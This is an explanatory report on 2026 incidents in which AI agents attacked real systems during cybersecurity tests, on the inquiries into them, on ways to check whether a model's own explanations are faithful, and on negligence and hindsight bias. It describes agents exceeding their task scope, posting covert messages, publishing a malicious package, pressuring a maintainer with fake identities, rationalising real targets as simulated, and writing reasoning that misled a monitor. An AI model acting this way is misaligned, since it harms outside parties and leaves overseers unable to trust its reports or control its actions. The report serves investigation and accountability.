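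Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task, but usually carried on. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. These findings all assume that the chain of thought reflects what drove the agents, which is open to doubt.

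The test itself also contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, and agents given impossible tasks had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this with a separate analysis. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

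### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training from May onwards, or how they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems after 13 July.

The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

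The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before agreeing to the inquiry, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented some useful experiments. For example, investigators could have told the model that the scorer checked only the final answer, and seen whether it still tried to break into other systems. If it had stopped trying, that would have been much stronger evidence about motive than labels on old transcripts.

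OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published findings. In return, if the two sides could not agree how to describe a redaction, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They reported that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how the company trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement that none of this distorted the findings.

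Even with full access, three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected them.

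They also judged that an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. A model from another company might have reduced the risk of bias. Hugging Face had used one for its own analysis, though only because the commercial models refused.

### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI was slow to publish details. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted it with the little OpenAI had released.

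Hugging Face's timeline is the most detailed account of the break-in itself. It groups about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters, quotes commands verbatim and gives times to the minute. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. It had no comparable view of what had happened inside OpenAI before the attack.

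OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood findings. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It had no code, did not quote the messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference, and omitted the exact prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly make up for the missing prompt by reporting that the agents were instructed to use one specific weakness and warned that other methods would fail.

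OpenAI's report lists earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared server, and the next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

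OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It does not explain why those leaders had not learned by 5 July what responders knew on 27 June, and says that it is still reviewing its processes. The terms of the outside inquiry excluded this question, which is one of the most important for accountability because it concerns decisions by people who can be asked to justify them.

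OpenAI is also the only source on how training contributed. It found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The admission is more credible because it is damaging to OpenAI, but no outside investigator has confirmed it.

The accounts also differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. The difference doesn't affect the main story and may exist because they counted different things. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their task did not include checking its claims.

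### Who should investigate?

METR had publicly proposed such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wanted companies to track cases in which agents clearly defied their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely.

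Such an investigation would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It would also look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could supply basic facts sooner.

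The investigators at OpenAI received some of the access that METR had proposed.

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps in most of them |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
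| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

Critics objected that an inquiry on a company's terms is not independent. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

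In the investigation's defence, OpenAI volunteered for something new when it gave outsiders unredacted reasoning text and let them publish unflattering findings. It also invited them back twice, at least partly to address gaps they had found in its data. Wijk and colleagues called this "an excellent precedent" for third-party investigations. METR's staff also openly stated the limits of their work, and much of the criticism draws on their disclosures.

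OpenAI deserves credit for this, but its goodwill is not a substitute for a right of access, because a company that dislikes the results of one voluntary inquiry can decline the next. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the data the investigators already had, because assembling the rest would take substantially longer. It provided a fuller set only after tests had shown how much was missing. An investigator with legal powers could have insisted on the broader data from the start, and could have asked why the warnings in June did not stop the tests.

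OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform the company's own technical report. This is useful for finding the facts, but it means the investigators contribute to the company's account as well as check it.

Even with legal powers, a regulator would face millions of words of reasoning text and would probably need AI to read them. It would also depend on OpenAI's engineers to explain how the systems worked. Legal duties to report incidents do not necessarily give outsiders access to transcripts.

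Congress, which can compel evidence, has started to ask questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. In the letter, available from Capitol Releases, he asked whether the company had restricted the outside investigators' access to information and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

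METR has since examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, a subject that the terms agreed in July excluded. METR's *Updates* lists a 22 October report for which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested the monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has published an assessment of an incident of its own. METR also agreed to an investigation with Anthropic but had listed no report from that work by late November.

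## Can an AI system say why it acted?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt based much of what they concluded about the agents' motives on text the agents had written while working. Most people dealing with an agent that has misbehaved have less evidence, so they ask the agent why it acted, as Crane did. Its fluent answer may be true, but a model can write an equally fluent answer that has nothing to do with the cause.

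### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. When someone asks an AI agent "why did you do that?", that text is the conversation, including the agent's own commands, followed by the question. The model then writes a new passage that fits the text, and it has no stored motive to look up.

Crane's agent could see both its standing instructions and the delete command, so it could compare them and correctly report that it had broken a rule. Anyone else who read the transcript could do the same. The agent's statement "I guessed" is harder to check because it concerns how the agent chose the command. It may be true, but models learn from many human apologies, and "I guessed" is a likely thing to write after a disaster, whatever caused it.

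An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the action. A model can give an unfaithful explanation without lying, because it may have no way of finding the true one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the total and the other worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

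Models have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials, but that is enough to show that its reports about itself were not entirely made up.

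### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can check an explanation most easily when they have supplied the cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, the right answer in every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models chose the answers the cues favoured more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote explanations defending those answers on the merits, and only one of the 426 that the researchers read mentioned the cue.

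Later models write much longer reasoning before they answer, but they still often leave out what influenced the answer. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a shortcut earned full marks for wrong answers. The models took the shortcut almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

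All of these models are old by late 2026. Anthropic still warns that models do not always write down everything they are thinking, and cites evaluations of Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026.

After a real incident, a reviewer does not know the cause in advance, as researchers do when they plant one in an experiment, so the reviewer cannot simply look for it in the AI system's written reasoning. That reasoning may include reasons that played no part in the action and omit one that was decisive.

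### Training a model to confess

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a December 2025 paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to train models to report on themselves honestly. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the score for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a coding task keeps any reward it got by cheating.

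Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess misbehaviour and tested it on tasks meant to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, cheating and scheming. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. The training accounts for only part of this result, as it improved honesty modestly.

A confession of this kind covers whether the model complied but may not explain why it didn't. It also can't include a fault the model didn't recognise. If a model has already concluded that an attack is permitted, even a sincere confession would omit the attack. Anthropic encountered this problem in the summer of 2026.

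### The belief that Anthropic accepted

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left access open by mistake. Claude regularly wrote that the internet it reached was a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had probably attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

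A month later, Anthropic was less sure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it suspected "motivated reasoning", in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them keep going. It had not yet established whether the models had worked out that the internet was real.

Anthropic withdrew the July inference in a longer assessment. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) dates the assessment to 9 September.

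The haste also affected the search for incidents. For the July report, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

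The assessment examined three of the four in depth. The worst involved Mythos 5, which tried to win a hacking exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic used four methods to find out why. Each has a weakness, and they don't all depend on the model telling the truth.

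### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers began with the text that Mythos 5 wrote before each action. In it, Mythos 5 generally called its surroundings a simulation and tended to treat signs of reality as signs of a very good simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

At action 81, however, the model encountered bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that this seemed like the real internet. At action 82 it questioned whether this was a simulation. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world supply-chain attack (an attack on people through software they trust) and would not be okay. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and continued.

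The passage as a whole shows that the model could state the relevant rule and spot relevant evidence, yet reached the conclusion that let it continue. A reviewer could quote action 81 to argue that the model knew, or the end of action 82 to argue that it didn't, but the full passage doesn't support either reading very well.

The researchers tested whether the evidence justified that conclusion by giving each result from the transcript, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asking whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent as belonging to the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27 per cent.

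The comparison is slightly unfair because the fresh copies were asked a direct question, while nobody had asked Mythos 5 anything during the incident. Mythos 5 had also read a statement that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation. Neither point explains why further evidence made so little difference over nearly 1,900 actions. The gap was smaller for the internal research model in another of the incidents. During a long stretch of testing whether the internet was real, that model labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 per cent for copies that saw each piece alone.

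The false explanation also misled an automated reviewer. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, an AI system that checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged around 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about half when the researchers left only the actions, results and user messages.

### Asking follow-up questions

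The second method imitates a person interrupting the agent. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and collect the model's answer. They can ask the same question hundreds of times at different points.

At around action 70, just after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online at around action 1,400, even though the model had kept collecting evidence that the internet was real.

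The answers also changed when the record changed. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the system periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, acknowledgements jumped from near zero to about 40 per cent, though little had happened in the outside world to cause this. A reviewer who asked just before the compaction would have got a very different impression from one who asked just after.

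Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, against 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when talking to people, though the company does not consider the effect large. The audience should have made no difference if the truth about the outside world were all that shaped the answers, but this doesn't mean that the private answers are necessarily more honest.

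Pressing Mythos 5 often made its answers worse. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7 per cent. At action 81, for example, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

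Other models instead conceded when questioned further. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In 75 per cent of samples, it first answered that it was authorised. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. It conceded every time. The second question nearly supplied the answer, so the concessions are weak evidence of what the model had thought during the attack.

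When directly accused of bias, the internal research model also conceded at least part of the accusation every time. Such questions don't always produce an admission, though, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23 per cent of the time.

### Resampling the action

Resampling tests possible reasons for a model's action without asking the model to explain it. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, change something the model saw, run the model from there many times, and count how often it acts the same way. If a model attacked because it believed its target was simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

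Anthropic tried this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the malicious package. The researchers added details such as genuine-looking security certificates. At action 67 this raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its conduct barely changed. It acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, whether the added evidence pointed to a real internet, a simulated one or neither. At action 58 the rate was higher, roughly 74 to 89 per cent, and the evidence again had no significant effect. In one run the model wrote that the index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

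This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The model's stated belief could change a great deal without changing its actions, so the belief probably wasn't what permitted them. It did matter somewhat, though. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

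The researchers suspected that the model carried on largely because it had already started. They inserted a message limiting it to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, 55 per cent when one of its own turns came in between, and 40 per cent when three did. Mythos 5 did not include having already started among its reasons, but this may have been one of the more important causes.

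Resampling can support a model's explanation too. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. When the researchers added a registration record for a company that had existed for years, the rate at which the model kept engaging with the target barely changed, from 69 to 67 per cent. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was wrong to believe it was authorised, but that belief does seem to have influenced what it did.

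A single transcript can also make a model look more careful than it is. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Replacing the name with an invented one brought the figure to zero, so the recognition did matter, but Anthropic may have been lucky that the model stopped in the original run.

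In resampling, an inserted clue may look artificial, and another model has to invent the results of any new actions. Most of the old transcript also stays in place, so a model may continue an attack partly because the transcript already contains one in progress. Resampling shows which changes would have altered the action under those conditions, but not what happened inside the model the first time.

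### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that pass through a model's network as it works. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of English.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens picked up words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text, although the model had written no such doubts. The autoencoder gave a larger signal, describing something real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page and filled in a test card number, while the autoencoder described a real page belonging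 to the payment company Stripe.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the autoencoder can make things up and the lens produces only scores for single words. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own and offers an innocent explanation for one of its findings. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and would probably have continued, so the description may only restate the text.

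Anthropic's researchers said they trust the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because people have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable for many purposes, but resampling has an advantage for checking whether a model's own account is true, because it doesn't assume the account is honest. All four methods relied on AI graders to sort more outputs than staff could check, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

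Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. It also found that some of the model's answers contradicted each other, so at least one in each pair cannot have been an honest report. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Causes outside the transcript

Some causes of a model's actions are decisions that the model never had access to. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model on them only if it accepted failure. Training for the second left those tasks out. Staff found the second version much more usable and only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it.

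Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. It trained an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of these exercises, then ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The company still found no single root cause.

Interviewing Mythos 5 would not have revealed that choice. A reviewer who wants to know why a model behaves as it does also has to ask the people who trained it.

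### The UK incident and its replays

Mythos 5 gave much the same explanation in a separate case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the volunteer who maintained the project to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

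AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools. Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the exercise's designers had made them up. Unlike Anthropic in July, AISI did not reach a conclusion about what the agent believed. It reported that the evidence was mixed and that it could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

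AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-ups on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary it was working from, removing language that wrongly described people as simulated and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the outside world, or asked it about the situation.

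With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 added it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A reviewer who asked only one of these questions could have misjudged the other models.

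Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the reasoning text gave no reason for accepting the harm.

When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of clearly invalid justification, including these:

| What Mythos 5 offered as evidence of a simulation | Why it proves nothing |
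|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | Many human programmers use Claude |
| The project's subject suits the theme of the exercise | Mythos 5 had searched for projects that suited the theme |
| The exercise must have a solution, and this is the only route left | This assumes that the attack is the intended solution |
| The computer's clock gives the year as 2026 | It was 2026 |

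All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would presumably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

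Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unauthorised actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the worst run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. Kumari reports that three other models began it in 0 to 13 per cent. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut Mythos 5's rate from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the researchers added proof that the developers were real.

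The warning worked, whereas the 16 clarifications in AISI's replays changed nothing. The different starting points probably explain much of this, since AISI's model was already about to submit the code. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum" and attributes it partly to the model's own progress notes, which treated the plan as already settled. The two teams' percentages are not directly comparable because they used different edits.

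Both teams ran their replays in simulations, which is a problem when the disputed explanation is that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it too often recognised that the setting was fake. They also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad conduct just because a model has written that the situation isn't real, since models sometimes write this when they are doing real work. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 per cent of the internal traffic it examined.

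### Leads and admissions

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on reasoning text and answers they could not verify, but add that they could not have analysed the incident without the reasoning text. Investigators can use even a doubtful explanation to decide what to test. Mythos 5 claimed that its target was simulated, which suggested an experiment that added evidence of a real target. The claim did badly in that experiment. Opus 4.7's claim to be authorised held up fairly well when tested with a notice saying that it wasn't. Someone with only the list of commands might not have thought of either experiment.

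That kind of test requires access to the model, which a customer such as Crane doesn't have. A customer can still check an agent's factual statements, as Lemkin did by trying the rollback that Replit's agent had called impossible. In Crane's case, a full transcript would show whether the agent really hadn't read Railway's documentation.

A model's admissions can also point to damage that nobody has noticed. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Opus 4.7 about its authorisation, one of its replies listed things it should not have done, including a command that had probably deleted a real user's account. The regret in this reply is not evidence of why the model sent the command, but Anthropic's timeline of the attack includes the deletion of a user account. The company that runs the site can look for the missing record.

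## Does it help that the decision seemed reasonable at the time?

Investigators may establish what an agent did and roughly why, but someone then has to judge the people who built it, deployed it or dismissed a warning about it. Those people often say their decision was reasonable given what they knew. Courts rightly take this argument seriously, but accepting it does not help whoever was harmed.

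### What a careful person would have done

In law, a person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and this harms someone they had a duty to protect. Doing one's best is no defence if a reasonable person would have done better. But courts judge the decision only by what the person knew or should have known when they made it.

In 1947, spinal anaesthetics paralysed two men who were having minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the courts accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not generally know of that danger until 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal found no negligence. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," wrote Lord Justice Denning.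 The ruling was fair to the anaesthetist, who could not have known of the danger, but the two men got no compensation.

The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a confirmation step for an agent's delete command would cost a company $5,000 a year, and the data is worth $200,000. If the yearly chance of a disastrous deletion is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2,000 and the company can reasonably skip the step. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20,000 and the company is negligent to skip it. Courts seldom have figures like these, but under the formula a finding of negligence can depend heavily on P, the probability of the loss, which a reviewer has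 to estimate after learning that the deletion happened.

What counts as reasonable also changes as knowledge spreads. Before April 2026, a small company might have said it never imagined an agent would find a token in an unrelated file and use it. That became harder to say after millions of people saw Crane's post about PocketOS.

Under negligence law, a loss caused by a reasonable decision stays with whoever suffered it, though strict liability can make someone else bear the loss even when nobody was careless.

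### Negligence and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person is negligent, rather than reckless, if they didn't see the risk but should have.

English criminal law makes a similar distinction. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, causing about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions because the jury should have considered whether the boys themselves had seen the risk.

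By that test, the Knight Capital staff who never read the 97 warning emails were careless, but anyone who had read and understood them and still let trading open might have been reckless.

In California, a jury may add punitive damages to compensation on grounds that include clear and convincing evidence of despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or ratified it. So a plaintiff has reason to find out who knew of a risk and how senior they were.

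### Judging when the outcome is known

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. In one experiment, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different one of these outcomes had occurred.

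| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whichever ending the students heard, they rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff then asked other participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates were still too high. They seemed unaware of how much knowing the ending had affected them.

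This is hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out, and people can make it even when they know the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate a set of mostly medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient recovered and −0.05 when he died, although the students had all the relevant information the doctor had. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count. A 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues, with 692 people, found a larger effect.

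In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge in case debris blocked the river and flooded nearby property. One group judged the precaution in advance, as if at a planning hearing, and 24 per cent thought a flood likely enough to justify it. A second group read parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Most of the second group thus condemned a decision that three-quarters of the first group had supported. A third group was warned about hindsight and told to resist it, but gave almost the same verdicts as the second.

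These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would. But professional experience may not help much. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked American magistrate judges how predictable the result of an appeal had been, and found hindsight bias in their answers.

Since warnings have so little effect, hiding the outcome from some reviewers is probably better. This is fairly easy with AI agents because their work is recorded in transcripts. An operator could cut the transcript off just before the disputed decision, mix it with transcripts of similar decisions that ended well, and ask people who don't know the case which decisions they would have stopped.

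### Careless decisions that end well

The outcome isn't always irrelevant. Suppose that half of all operators are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in a given year, while the other half are careless and have a 10 per cent chance. If a reviewer knows only that an operator had a disaster, the probability that the operator was careless is

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

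A year without a disaster, by contrast, lowers the probability of carelessness only from 50 to about 48 per cent, so a good outcome is very weak evidence of care. Once the reviewer can see which precautions the operator took, a good or bad outcome adds much less evidence. The students in Baron and Hershey's study already had the relevant facts, so they had little reason to be influenced by whether the patient lived.

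People judge decisions generously when things end well. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked NASA staff and students, among others, to assess a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, and in another the craft was lost. In a third, a design flaw caused a fault, but the mission survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. Participants rated the manager about as highly in the lucky version as in the trouble-free one.

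Reviewers usually don't rate such a manager, because most reviews start only after harm has occurred. If the volume that Crane's agent deleted had held only test data, the agent would still have guessed, and PocketOS would still have left a powerful token where an agent could find it, but probably nobody outside the company would have heard about the deletion. An operator who reviews only disasters will punish some people for bad luck and overlook many who were careless.

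### A doubt on the record

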